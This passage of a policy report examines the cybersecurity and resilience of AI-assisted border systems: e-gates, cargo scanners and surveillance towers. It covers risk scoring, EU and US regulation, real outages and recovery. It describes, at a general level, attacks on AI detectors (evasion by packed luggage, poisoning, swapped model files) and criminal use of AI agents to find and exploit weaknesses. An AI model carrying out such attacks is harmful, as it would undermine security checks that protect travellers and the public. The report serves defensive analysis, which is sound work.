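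The figure of 10^−40 is too low for a real port, because the lanes would still share the weather, the electricity supply and perhaps a software update. Any of these could stop every lane at once. Such common-cause failures would almost certainly close the port long before 20 unrelated faults coincided, so analysts who assume that failures are independent can greatly underestimate the danger.

NIST warns about a similar problem when analysts add up risks. The overall harm is normally no greater than the worst result of any single risk, but it can be greater when several risks materialise together. In the EU ranking, the scenario closest to the shared server is the failure of a connected network, which ranks twelfth. That rank may be reasonable while most customs scanners are stand-alone and officers can disconnect the rest, but it would be much less so if officers needed the network to see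 the images.

### Multiplying ranks

The levels from 1 to 5 rank outcomes, but the gaps between them may be very uneven. An impact of 5 could be a hundred times worse than an impact of 4, so a score of 15 doesn't mean 2.5 times as much risk as a score of 6.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose the agency with the two scanners also considers a power fault that closes one crossing, and gives it an impact of 4 and a likelihood of 4. It scores 16, just above the 15 for malware on the connected scanner. Now suppose the agency estimates the actual costs and probabilities, again with invented figures:

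Power fault: 50% × €200,000 = €100,000

Malware: 10% × €20 million = €2 million

The expected loss from malware is 20 times that from a power outage, but malware has the lower score, so an agency that relied on the scores would buy a generator before it protected its systems against malware.

Using money and percentages throughout would avoid this problem, but nobody has good data on how often attackers infect border scanners, so a figure of 10 percent may look more reliable than it is. NIST cautions that calculations become much less rigorous when they contain hidden guesses.

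The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses phrases such as "highly likely" and "almost certainly" in its forecasts, and British government analysts tie each phrase to a set range of probabilities. Readers can then check over time whether "highly likely" events happen at a rate within the stated range. They can't check the EU's likelihood ratings this way because those ratings have no published probabilities.

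### Attackers adapt, and victims keep quiet

Unlike storms, attackers can adapt to defences, which NIST calls "threat shifting". They can wait, choose another target, bring more resources or change their method. For example, if a port secures its scanners, smugglers may bribe a clerk for a container's PIN code instead. An attack on the scanners is then less likely, but just as much cocaine may still enter the port.

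Past incidents are a better guide to equipment failures than to attacks. A site that has never been attacked may be well protected, or it may have been a less attractive target than a neighbouring site. The likelihood of an attack also changes during the year. Border experts told Chatzis and Stavrou that criminals prefer busy seasons, when officers are less likely to catch them, so an annual average could understate the risk in a busy month such as August.

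The record is even less reliable because agencies may hide attacks to protect their reputation or an investigation, and they can't report intrusions they never noticed.

National statistics help only a little. The UK agency received 1,831 reports of cyber-attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the agency managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and believed that about three quarters were linked to foreign states. These figures show that hostile states are active, but analysts can't use them to calculate one scanner's probability of attack without knowing how many scanners there were and how many of those scanners attackers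 tried to reach.

### Do the low likelihoods still hold?

The EU completed its assessment before AI-assisted attacks increased sharply. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using software in which AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. It was designed for authorised security tests. They often ran it on cheap open models or bought access to other models from illegal resellers.

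The agency said that these tools exploited no new kinds of weakness and gave typical attackers no new capability. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the attacks target easy ways in, such as default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems. The tools mainly make familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

Even so, persistence can greatly increase the likelihood of harm. Suppose, as another invented example, that a maintenance portal faces 10 independent attempts a year and each has a 1 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

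1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%

If AI tools raise the number of attempts to 100 but each still has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 63 percent. If the agency then replaces a weak password and cuts the success rate to 0.1 percent per attempt, that chance falls to 9.5 percent. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't, since an attacker who fails with one password may fail with it a hundred times. But the example shows why basic precautions matter more when attempts are easy to make.

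The rise should make little difference for a scanner with no outside connection. An AI agent still can't reach the scanner over the internet, although it might infect a laptop or USB stick that a technician later plugs in. The experts' low rating for denial of service on closed networks still seems reasonable.

A low likelihood score for break-ins through remote maintenance now looks out of date, although the EU experts already ranked maintenance access second. On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned of AI-assisted campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement, and named supplier portals as a possible way in, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. ITPro reports that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations in Britain began through one of four routes, including the misuse of valid accounts and the exploitation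 of remote services. A manufacturer's technician uses a valid account and a remote service to repair a scanner.

The same is true of connected systems in general. The Hindustan Times article cites a New York Times report that intruders had breached several US government systems, including an FBI database that police use to share information about warrants. Officials suspected that hackers linked to China had used one of these AI tools, though US agencies had not publicly confirmed this and China rejected the allegation. The database holds the kind of records that make a connected border system valuable to an intruder, although it isn't a border scanner itself.

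These warnings cover many sectors, so they can't show how much more often attackers now target border equipment, but they do justify a new assessment. Another NCSC post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), goes further and describes AI progress as changing "the risk calculus for all organisations".

### The case for expert scores

The main argument for asking experts is that there is often no other way to get an estimate. If analysts had waited for a confirmed case of a manufacturer sabotaging a European scanner, they would have left maintenance access off the list. Experts who have watched technicians connect without supervision can recognise the danger before anyone exploits it.

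Experts can also rank many risks without multiplying anything. The EU group found that unauthorised physical access would do as much harm as misuse of maintenance access but was much less likely, so misuse of maintenance access ranks higher under any sensible scoring system. In the example of the two scanners, the connected one is worse on both impact and likelihood, so it ranks higher whatever the exact numbers are. The exact numbers matter only when one risk is more likely and the other more harmful, as with the power fault and the malware. In those cases, an agency should consider more than the score.

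NIST acknowledges that risk assessments are often imprecise. Experts may rate the same evidence differently, especially if nobody has defined the levels. NIST recommends defining each level with examples and recording the reason for each rating. A reader who disagrees can then challenge the reason, such as the assumption that a scanner is isolated. The EU group recorded many of its reasons, so outsiders can see the tension between stand-alone equipment and remote maintenance even without the scores.

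Analysts can also give a range instead of a single value. Some of the EU experts thought malware was unlikely because most scanners were stand-alone, while the group as a whole considered infection by USB stick realistic. A range would have shown this disagreement. Separate scores for isolated and connected equipment would have been even more useful, because agencies could see how connecting their equipment would change their risk before they did it.

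Expert scores are also quick to revise. It could take years to collect data on enough incidents to measure the effect of AI-assisted attacks on scanners, but a panel could reconsider 13 likelihoods in a few weeks. The Czech cybersecurity agency NÚKIB says a review of how countries are applying the EU's supplier toolbox will follow in 2027. The same governments could use that review to rescore the risks, although that isn't its purpose.

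## Which rules require these threats to be assessed?

No single law makes a border agency assess every threat to an AI system and everything it depends on. Separate rules cover the model, the device, the network and the building, whether the system is a face-matching gate at an EU airport or a customs X-ray scanner at an EU seaport with a model that flags suspicious shapes. These rules place duties on different organisations, such as the manufacturer or the airport operator, and some exempt the agencies that use the equipment.

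### The model: the EU's AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply only to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 15, the provider (usually the manufacturer) must design such a system to withstand attempts by outsiders to change its use, output or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. The article lists poisoning and evasion, so it clearly covers attacks on the model. It also covers some infrastructure attacks, because a system has weaknesses outside its model. Under one of the act's recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding, providers should consider the underlying computer infrastructure where appropriate.

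Foreign manufacturers have the same duties. The AI Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Article 15 is poorly suited to threats from maintenance because it concerns "unauthorised third parties", and maintenance technicians have authorised access. The experts who assessed the EU's detection equipment ranked misuse of such access second among their 13 risks. A technician who goes beyond the agreed repair may count as unauthorised, but the company responsible for assessing that danger would often be the technician's employer.

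### Is the gate high-risk, and is the scanner?

Which rules apply depends on what the system is for. Annex III of the act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including migration, asylum and border control. The border uses include lie detectors, tools that assess the risk a traveller poses, and tools that help officials examine asylum or visa applications. They also include systems that detect, recognise or identify people, except those that verify travel documents.

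A gate that only compares a traveller's face with the photograph in their passport is probably not high-risk, because the act treats confirming a claimed identity differently from finding out who someone is. A gate that searches a collection of photographs to identify a traveller belongs on the act's high-risk list. Two gates with the same camera and cable could therefore be subject to different legal requirements, even though an intruder could attack both in the same way.

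A surveillance tower that detects people near the border appears to be high-risk even if it doesn't identify them. The cargo scanner probably isn't, because it examines goods. Similarly, a risk-scoring tool would be on the list if it scores travellers, but not if it scores only containers.

Aviation security has its own EU law, and most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to X-ray machines for airport security. Instead, the European Commission must take the act's requirements into account when it writes technical rules for approving security equipment that uses AI. This obligation has applied since 27 July 2026, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act.

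According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 mean that a system stays on the list even if an officer checks its results. A provider can still argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people. The provider must document its reasoning before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see it.

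The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) should help with borderline cases. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) notes that the Commission took comments until 23 June. The Commission cautions that the examples in the draft are not exhaustive and may change. The act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Ordinary border checks don't obviously qualify for this exclusion, but a tower that an army operates might.

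### When the AI duties begin

Article 15 does not yet bind any border system. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed this to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Older systems have more time to comply. A manufacturer that first sold a model of gate before December 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A gate that the border police install in 2026 could therefore run for nearly four years before anyone has to show that it meets Article 15.

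AI components of the EU's large shared databases, such as the Entry/Exit System, have a later compliance deadline of 31 December 2030 if they were in service before 2 August 2027, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

### The device, the network and the building

The Cyber Resilience Act covers devices, requiring manufacturers of products with digital parts to assess the products' cybersecurity risks and fix vulnerabilities for a set period after sale. In the version adopted in 2024, the duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting applies from September 2026, and most other duties apply from December 2027. The act exempts products developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence, and products designed to handle classified information. A commercial gate or scanner doesn't become exempt just because a border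 agency buys it.

The act mostly does not apply to scanners already in use unless someone substantially modifies them, and some, like those at Antwerp, stay in use for about 20 years.

A high-risk gate that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements will also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers it. This spares the manufacturer a second assessment, and it works well if the first one included attacks on the model, as it should according to the AI Act's recitals. For a cargo scanner outside the high-risk list, the AI Act does not require the manufacturer to consider a suitcase packed to mislead the detector.

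Two directives cover organisations rather than products. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) describes NIS2 as strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, with physical security left to its "sister directive", the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The two overlap a little, because NIS2 requires the organisations it covers to protect the surroundings of their computers, as well as manage risks from suppliers and keep backups. Under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, governments choose which organisations count as critical, and those organisations must then assess hazards including storms, accidents and sabotage.

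Both directives exclude public bodies that work in national security, public security, defence or law enforcement, so they do not cover border police. Customs agencies are harder to classify because they collect taxes as well as investigate smuggling. A recital to NIS2 keeps bodies within its scope if only a marginal part of their work is in the excluded areas, so whether customs agencies are covered may vary by country. Governments can also exempt companies that serve only the excluded bodies, and these companies could include some maintenance firms.

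The airport operator may therefore have to assess the risk of a power cut that would stop the gate, while the police who rely on the gate have no duty under NIS2 to assess their own network. The Commission's January 2026 proposal to amend NIS2 would clarify which healthcare, electricity, hydrogen and chemical organisations the directive covers, but those changes wouldn't extend it to border police.

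Other laws fill part of the gap. The regulation that created the Entry/Exit System requires each country to have a security plan and a disaster recovery plan for its part of the system, including physical protection of the data. A separate 2023 regulation sets cybersecurity rules for EU agencies, including eu-LISA. The security requirements for a customs scanner with no link to such a database depend much more on national rules and the purchase contract.

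| Part | Face-matching gate at an EU airport | Customs X-ray scanner at an EU seaport |
|---|---|---|
| Model | AI Act if the gate identifies people; probably not if it only checks a passport photograph | Probably not high-risk under the AI Act |
| Device | Cyber Resilience Act for new products | Cyber Resilience Act for new products |
| Agency's network | NIS2 exempts border police, but Entry/Exit System rules apply to connected equipment | NIS2 may apply, depending on how the country classifies customs |
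| Building and power | The two directives may cover the airport operator and electricity company | The two directives may cover the port operator and electricity company |

### Two reviews in the United States

A US agency that wants to use AI may need two reviews, one of which is for cybersecurity. Under federal information security law and policy, a system cannot go into use until an official accepts its risks, based on an assessment of its safeguards. This review applies whether or not the system contains AI. NIST's catalogue of safeguards covers physical access, emergency power, maintenance and suppliers as well as passwords and networks.

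The other review comes from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the results and make sure a person can intervene. The assessment must cover topics such as the system's purpose, the quality of its data and its possible effects on people, but it doesn't have to cover cybersecurity.

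The face-matching gate could count as high-impact, since a match affects how an officer treats a traveller. But an agency could argue that the officer makes the decision, particularly if someone compares the face and passport by eye after every failed match. The memorandum presumes that some uses are high-impact, including certain kinds of biometric identification, and an agency that disagrees must record why.

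A scanner without a detection model doesn't need an AI review. If CBP later adds an anomaly detection model to its scanners, it will have to decide whether the model's warning is a principal basis for searching a truck or one factor among several.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2025) issued its own directive in September 2025, covering AI from planning to retirement. The directive's public summary describes how the agency reviews, approves and tracks each use, decides which ones are high-impact, and writes impact assessments for systems that affect civil rights, safety or access to services. This should at least give each AI system an official record, but the record will include the camera, cable and power supply only if staff define the system broadly enough.

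In 2024 DHS published safety and security guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure that cover three separate kinds of risk: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or implementation of AI. An AI agent that guesses the password to a maintenance portal is an example of the first kind. A suitcase packed to mislead an AI scanner is an attack on AI, and a surveillance tower model that stops recognising people in heavy rain is a design failure. A cut power cable is harder to classify, because it interrupts the AI's service but whoever cut it may not know that the site uses AI.

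The guidelines were always voluntary, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that led to them. They are still useful as a checklist, particularly because the third category prompts analysts to consider harm that involves no attacker.

### Why the towers escaped the rights test

DHS decided that its detection towers were not a "rights-impacting" use of AI because they only detect. The Marshall Project's *How AI Surveillance Tech is Creeping From the Southern Border* still described this as the department's policy in February 2026. EFF objects that the towers can take high-resolution images, which the government could analyse later.

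By then, M-25-21 had replaced the earlier OMB memorandum that the term "rights-impacting" comes from, so the question now is whether the towers are "high-impact". The Marshall Project doesn't mention a decision on that. DHS could reach the same answer as before by arguing that a Border Patrol agent reviews each detection before sending a patrol. The counter-argument is that agents often wouldn't send a patrol without the tower's alert. The EU's list is clearer because it includes the detection of people, and human review doesn't change the classification.

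Neither test measures how attractive a system is to an attacker. A broken camera on a tower may not violate anyone's rights, but it leaves a stretch of border unwatched. An agency that looks closely only at high-impact AI could therefore spend little time on a system that smugglers have a strong motive to disable.

### Who checks the equipment before CBP buys it?

U.S. Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Michael Guest wrote to DHS in July 2025 about the cybersecurity of border technology, including towers, drones, biometric tools and the network that coordinates enforcement along the border (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). They asked how the department assessed and fixed weaknesses, how much it spent on protection and how much it needed. They also asked how it planned to build basic safeguards into future purchases.

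Three months later, DHS dissolved PARM, the office that oversaw its largest purchases. PARM had run the approval process and judged whether programmes had broken their cost or schedule limits. DHS said closing it would reduce redundancy and make oversight more efficient. GAO found that in January 2026 officials still didn't know who would make those judgements or how much oversight the department would keep. By May, the procurement office was setting up a division to take on part of the work.

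PARM's closure disrupted at least one security programme, although PARM wasn't a cybersecurity team and DHS has a separate office for testing. Officials who supply monitoring tools to federal agencies blamed the closure and a government shutdown for delaying their main operational test. Staff losses may be a bigger problem, since eight of the 27 programmes GAO reviewed lost at least 20 percent of their staff in a year.

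DHS's test rules are fairly strict on paper. Before a programme reaches full production, it must complete an assessment of cyber resilience, and the people who run its operational tests must be independent of the programme, the developer and the users. The results so far are uneven:

- Face matching has met all four of its main requirements for air and sea travel. The last operational test at sea was in fiscal year 2023, and officials expect any further testing to be limited because both settings use the same technology.
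- The older surveillance towers have met their three main requirements, none of which is about cyber-attacks. Testing for future deployments had not begun.
- The programme that links CBP's scanners had not tested any of its four main requirements and was rewriting them. An independent team was helping to plan the tests.
- The platform that processes US import and export data had no cybersecurity testing in fiscal year 2025.

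A missing test doesn't mean that a system is insecure, and a programme can assess cyber resilience without making it a main requirement. But if it is a main requirement with a pass mark, a failure can show up in a public audit. This happened with the Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) scanners for carry-on bags. They met all four of their main requirements in GAO's previous review, but in the latest one, two versions no longer met the requirement for cyber resilience. TSA said it was working with the vendors to fix them.

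### Technical guidance

Agencies can use technical guidance to assess threats that the law covers only in general terms. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft that applies its cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST has also been adapting its catalogue of safeguards to different kinds of AI system. This could be particularly useful to US border agencies, because their security reviewers already use the catalogue and could add questions about poisoning or evasion without a new procedure.

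The ETSI baseline has 13 principles covering an AI system from design to disposal. The last is about disposing of data and models, a stage missing from the EU's 13 scenarios for detection equipment.

In December 2025, CISA, its Australian counterpart and several partner agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. They advise operators to consider first whether they need AI for the task. Those who do should test it, keep people involved in decisions and make sure the equipment can fail safely. The guidance is for industrial sites such as power and water plants, but much of it would suit a scanning lane, where software works alongside an X-ray source and moving trucks.

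None of this guidance is binding, but an agency can make parts of it binding by writing them into a purchase contract. That may be the quickest way to cover a European customs scanner that falls outside the AI Act.

### Threats that fall between the reviews

The clearest gap is in testing for suitcases packed to mislead a detector. A cybersecurity reviewer may find nothing wrong, because nobody has broken into the scanner or changed its software. Someone reviewing the AI would be more likely to think of the problem, but may never examine the scanner if it falls outside the high-risk or high-impact category. Even a scanner that gets both reviews could pass them without being tested this way, if the AI review measures only accuracy on ordinary luggage.

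A similar problem arises if someone turns a camera a few degrees. The AI reviewers test the tower's model on properly aimed footage, and the cybersecurity reviewers check that the video link is secure. Both reviews can be correct without anyone checking whether the system would detect the change in view.

Another gap can open when a model is changed after testing. Suppose an agency tests a model before deployment, and a technician replaces the file two years later. The original test does not cover the new file, even if a security check confirms that the technician had permission to install it. Someone has to link security checks to accuracy testing, for example by requiring a new accuracy test after every update.

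Divided ownership can also leave gaps in an assessment. Airlines and cruise lines own the cameras used for CBP's face matching, so a review that covers only CBP's own equipment would miss the first step in the process.

One reasonable view is that existing reviews are enough. The US security review already covers power, buildings, maintenance and suppliers, so another one could repeat the same questions and take staff away from fixing known faults. DHS cited redundancy when it closed PARM. EU lawmakers accepted a similar argument when they let compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act count towards Article 15 of the AI Act.

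This argument is convincing for most infrastructure attacks. An agency doesn't need a special AI review to find a shared password or an unlocked cabinet, and audits of CBP's app and staff accounts found serious weaknesses using ordinary methods. Those audits also show that an agency can fail to follow the rules it already has.

The case is weaker where assessing a threat takes knowledge from both sides. A third review wouldn't necessarily help, because its staff could draw the same boundaries. It would be cheaper to give the existing reviewers one shared list of scenarios for each site, with a named person responsible for each scenario. The suitcase, the turned camera and the replaced file would then each be someone's responsibility, whatever legal category the equipment is in.

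## What keeps a site working during an attack?

Some defences keep a failure from spreading, and others let officers keep working without the part that failed. Each one costs money, takes staff time or weakens detection, so an agency has to decide which failures it most needs to survive.

### Keeping a failure small

Network segmentation divides a site's computers into groups and lets only approved traffic pass between them. Malware on an office laptop then has no direct route to the scanning lanes. The NIS Cooperation Group recommends it for connected equipment because an intruder who enters through one device will find it harder to reach the rest. The extra work is mostly administrative, since someone has to decide what may cross each boundary and revise the rules whenever a scanner needs a new data feed. Staff in a hurry may also open a boundary to get an image through and forget to close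 it.

Stand-alone equipment is the most complete form of separation. The EU experts rated it highly as a protection, even though it makes detection much less effective. They gave no figure for this loss, which arises because an officer at an isolated console can't send a puzzling image to a colleague at another port, and a central model can't compare it with earlier scans of the same truck. Isolated machines also can't be monitored in real time or have their settings and maintenance managed centrally, which were the main reasons large airports connected theirs.

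A one-way link is a possible compromise. Its hardware sends images out but can't carry anything back, so an intruder in the central office can't use the link to reach the scanner. The manufacturer can't use it to reach the scanner either, so updates and repairs need another route.

Supervising maintenance guards against misused access, but it takes an official's time and sometimes delays the repair. If a lane fails at 2 a.m. and the only official qualified to watch a remote session starts at 8, the lane goes six hours without scanning before the repair can begin. Managers will be most tempted to skip supervision in an emergency, when an impostor also has the best chance of getting in.

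### Replacing what fails

Batteries can keep a lane running for minutes or hours after a power cut, and a generator can run for as long as it has fuel. Both need regular tests and must power the network equipment and cooling as well as the scanner. A second data cable needs its own route, because a digger can cut both cables if they share a trench.

Backup communication links for patrols are also important. At the Gaza barrier, for example, lookouts saw the attackers but could not get mortar support. These links are hard to provide in remote areas. On the US border with Canada, 28 of 49 Border Patrol stations reported problems with their ordinary radios, according to GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026).

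The NIS Cooperation Group found that backup scanners are difficult to arrange and that replacements take a long time to buy. A mobile scanner could fill in at some sites, but not in heavy rain, snow or strong wind.

A site that keeps local copies of watchlists and travellers' photographs can continue some checks when it cannot reach the central database. The copies go out of date, so they may not include a fugitive whom police added an hour ago, and each copy gives thieves another place to steal the data.

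The chip in a traveller's passport also provides a local copy of their photograph. On 6 October 2026, British gates began switching to a system that relies less on this copy and compares the traveller's face with government records, so most people don't need to take out their passport. According to the Home Office's *Airports to go contactless in major boost for UK passengers*, the system is up to 25 percent faster and every gate will have it by early 2027. Passengers must still carry their passports, and the gates keep their passport readers for further checks. The passports and readers could provide a fallback for identity checks if the records became unavailable, but not for watchlist checks.

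### When all the gates fail

Accidental outages are the best available evidence of what an attack on passport gates could do. All 78 automatic gates at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport stopped working at about 6 a.m. on Sunday 18 October 2026 and were back by about 3 p.m. The Royal Marechaussee, the military police force that checks passports there, blamed an IT malfunction and said there was "no indication whatsoever" of a cyber-attack (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Border police won’t publish Schiphol e-gate investigation*). The accounts contain no mention of AI.

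One fault stopped all 78 gates, so having many gates gave no protection against this common-cause failure. The Marechaussee opened every desk and checked passports less thoroughly. Passengers waited an hour on average and up to an hour and a half.

The airport said a few hundred people missed their flights, according to Metro's *Storing op Schiphol verholpen, honderden reizigers misten vlucht* (2026). In Up in the Sky's *Duizenden passagiers missen vlucht op Schiphol* (2026), Marnix Fruitema, head of the airline association Barin, put the number in the thousands. He also suspected that the EU's Entry/Exit System, which airlines had wanted to delay, was to blame, but nobody has established this.

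Lighter checks shortened the queues, but they could also help someone with a forged passport get through. An attacker who could stop the gates would know when the lighter checks were likely to begin.

At 7:44 p.m. on 7 May 2024, Britain's Home Office lost part of its network, which disabled both the passport e-gates and the officers' desks at every port of entry. The gates compare faces with passport photographs, so the failure stopped a face-matching system even though nothing was wrong with the matching itself. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Passport e-Gates Network Outage* (2024), Lord Sharpe, a Home Office minister, said officers switched to laptops that did not need the network and to the Warnings Index, a watchlist. Service returned just after midnight.

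Officers needed the laptops because the usual fallback, sending everyone to a desk, had failed along with the gates. Even with the laptops, many passengers waited two to three hours. Tom Pursglove, the border minister, told MPs that technical staff had responded within six minutes and that the operational fallback had started within an hour (Parallel Parliament's *Passport e-Gates Network Outage Debate* (2024)). He said officers had maintained all security checks and there was no sign of malicious activity.

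Engineers traced the fault to a lack of capacity in equipment that directs traffic within the data centres, which resulted from changes meant to modernise the network and make it more resilient. They have since roughly doubled the capacity. Baroness Randerson, an opposition peer, called it the third gate failure in a year, though Lord Sharpe said the causes were unrelated. One of the earlier failures came on the Saturday of a bank holiday weekend in May 2023, and passengers complained of waiting in line for several hours, according to TRT World's *System glitch causes major delays at UK airports nationwide*.

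Randerson also said the government had been lucky in 2024, because the network failed on a midweek evening in a quiet month. An attacker could choose a busier time, such as a bank holiday. Recovery would probably also take longer after an attack, because engineers would first have to make sure the intruder had gone, as those in Albania had to.

Neither government has published a full investigation. The Marechaussee is withholding its findings for operational reasons. Pursglove refused a request for a report on the British failure, saying governments never comment on the performance of border systems (Parallel Parliament's *Immigration Controls* (2024)). Secrecy may deny attackers useful details, but it makes it harder for other airports to check whether they have the same fault.

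### An invented example: the queue after the gates return

Suppose 1,000 travellers arrive at an airport each hour. The gates can handle 800 an hour and the desks 300, so the airport normally copes with 100 to spare. Then the gates fail for two hours:

Waiting when the gates return: (1,000 − 300) × 2 = 1,400

Time to clear the queue: 1,400 ÷ (1,100 − 1,000) = 14 hours

If everyone shares one line, the longest wait is about 84 minutes, not 14 hours, for someone who arrives 36 minutes into the failure. But the airport has almost no spare capacity all day. If the gates work for five hours and then fail for another two, 2,300 people will be waiting when the second failure ends, and the queue will take 23 hours to clear. An attacker could time two failures this way, which would seldom happen by accident.

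Extra officers can shorten the queue considerably. The table assumes that they can process another 200 travellers an hour.

| Response | Waiting when the gates return | Time to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|
| No extra officers | 1,400 | 14 hours |
| Extra officers throughout the failure, who then leave | 1,000 | 10 hours |
| Extra officers throughout the failure, who stay until the queue clears | 1,000 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
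| Extra officers who arrive an hour late but stay until the queue clears | 1,200 | 4 hours |

Keeping the extra officers on after the gates are working again saves far more time than bringing them in an hour earlier. At a real airport, arrivals usually drop at night, so the queue would clear faster, but a wave of delayed flights could lengthen it again.

### Switching off part of the Entry/Exit System

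When a system is too slow to keep up, officials can also suspend its most time-consuming step. The morning after the Entry/Exit System's full launch on 10 April 2026, the airports in Lisbon, Porto and Faro stopped collecting fingerprints and face images, then resumed in the afternoon. At Milan Linate, by contrast, only 34 of 156 passengers boarded one flight to Manchester, according to Biometric Update's *EES rollout triggers delays, biometric suspensions at EU airports*. EU rules allowed such partial suspensions for 90 days after the launch, with a possible 60-day extension.

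French police, who check travellers at Dover before they cross the Channel, suspended biometric registration there on 23 May. Processing time for tourist traffic inside the port fell from about two and a half hours to 50 minutes the same day, according to LBC's *French authorities 'suspend new EU border checks'* (2026). Queues of around two hours remained on the approach roads.

These suspensions continued through the summer. In August, Macdonald (2026) reported in *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* that authorities were switching the system off when it could not handle the number of travellers. The Netherlands was among the nine countries allowed to delay full enforcement. The Marechaussee blamed the delay on difficulties developing the software and outages in the system itself, according to Up in the Sky's *Chaotisch EES-systeem uitgesteld* (2026).

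Airlines and airports want border authorities to be able to suspend the whole system when waits become excessive. That would help passengers with flights to catch, but officers would lose the comparison that exposed someone using two identities in Romania. Even a partial suspension leaves a lasting gap, because officers can't later compare fingerprints that nobody collected. Suspensions are also fairly predictable, so someone who wants to avoid giving fingerprints could travel when one is likely, such as on a holiday weekend, without having to attack the system.

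Before the Entry/Exit System, officers stamped passports, which needs no electricity or network. Dutch border police stopped stamping them on 10 April, according to Up in the Sky's *Paspoortcontrole op Nederlandse luchthavens is veranderd* (2026). An agency that gives up stamps needs another way to record entries during an outage, such as saving them in a file at the desk and uploading it later.

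### When the system runs but may be wrong

When a gate fails completely, officers have to stop using it. They face a harder decision when a scanner still works but its model may have been altered, or when an intruder may have edited a watchlist. Closing the lane causes a queue, and the suspicion may turn out to be false. Leaving it open could let contraband through for days.

An agency can more easily decide when to stop trusting a machine if it agrees on the grounds in advance. A model file that doesn't match its approved hash should be enough reason to stop using that machine. An unexplained administrator login might instead call for an immediate test with known images. The agency also needs someone on duty at night with the authority to close a lane. But if one odd sign closes every lane, an attacker can shut the port by planting that sign. It is usually more sensible to close the suspect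 lane first and test the others, unless they all share the suspect part.

A site can also keep the scanner running but stop relying on its model to clear trucks. Officers can still follow up the model's alarms, because a search will show whether each one was right. They read every image themselves and open a random selection of the trucks that look clean. This is slower than normal but faster than opening every truck. It fails if someone has tampered with the images as well as the model, because the officers would then be reading false images.

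The agency must also check the decisions made since it last knew the system was sound. In another invented example, a lane scans 500 trucks a day and last passed a test ten days ago, which leaves 5,000 images in doubt. A clean copy of the model could reanalyse them quickly, but an officer spending two minutes on each would need about 167 hours.

The agency could check a random sample of 300 images instead. If the tampering affected 1 percent of the images, the sample has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the attacker altered the result for a single truck, the chance of the sample including that truck is only 6 percent. A smuggler may well want only one truck to pass, so officers should also prioritize shipments that resemble known smuggling cases. The cargo will have left by the time they check, but police may still be able to trace it.

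All of this requires records. The NIS Cooperation Group warns that the software supplied with detection equipment may keep data only briefly, and that poor tracking of access and incidents makes faults harder to investigate. Storing records for longer costs money and gives a thief more to take. The agency should keep at least one copy where the scanner's administrators can't change it.

To restore the system, technicians first disconnect it and preserve the evidence, then find and close the intruder's way in. They rebuild the software from a copy that predates the intrusion, which may not be the newest backup, and check that the copy matches a hash stored elsewhere. They then replace the passwords and keys, test the machine on images with known contents, and run it alongside manual inspection before reconnecting it.

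An old backup works well for a model, which may change only a few times a year, but badly for a watchlist. Restoring a list from two weeks ago would drop every fugitive added since then and bring back people whom police had rightly removed. Collecting the missing changes again from the police forces and courts that ordered them would be slow, so a separate log of every change is worth keeping.

### Are there enough people to take over?

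All these fallbacks depend on staff. More than 90 million of the roughly 132 million passengers who arrive each year use the British gates, so the desks would have to handle about three times their usual load if every gate failed. Pursglove told MPs that without the gates, every night would look like the night of the outage. During the outage, Border Force brought in staff who did not normally work at the desks.

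A GAO audit of the US northern border found a shortage of the Border Patrol specialists who answer agents' radio calls and watch the feeds from camera towers and ground sensors. At the end of fiscal year 2024, the Border Patrol had filled 88 of 115 of these posts, or 77 percent. In the Swanton sector, which covers part of the border with Quebec, the figure was 57 percent, even though Swanton accounted for nearly four-fifths of that year's apprehensions along the northern border. Officials in three sectors said their communications centres did not have enough staff to monitor the equipment fully.

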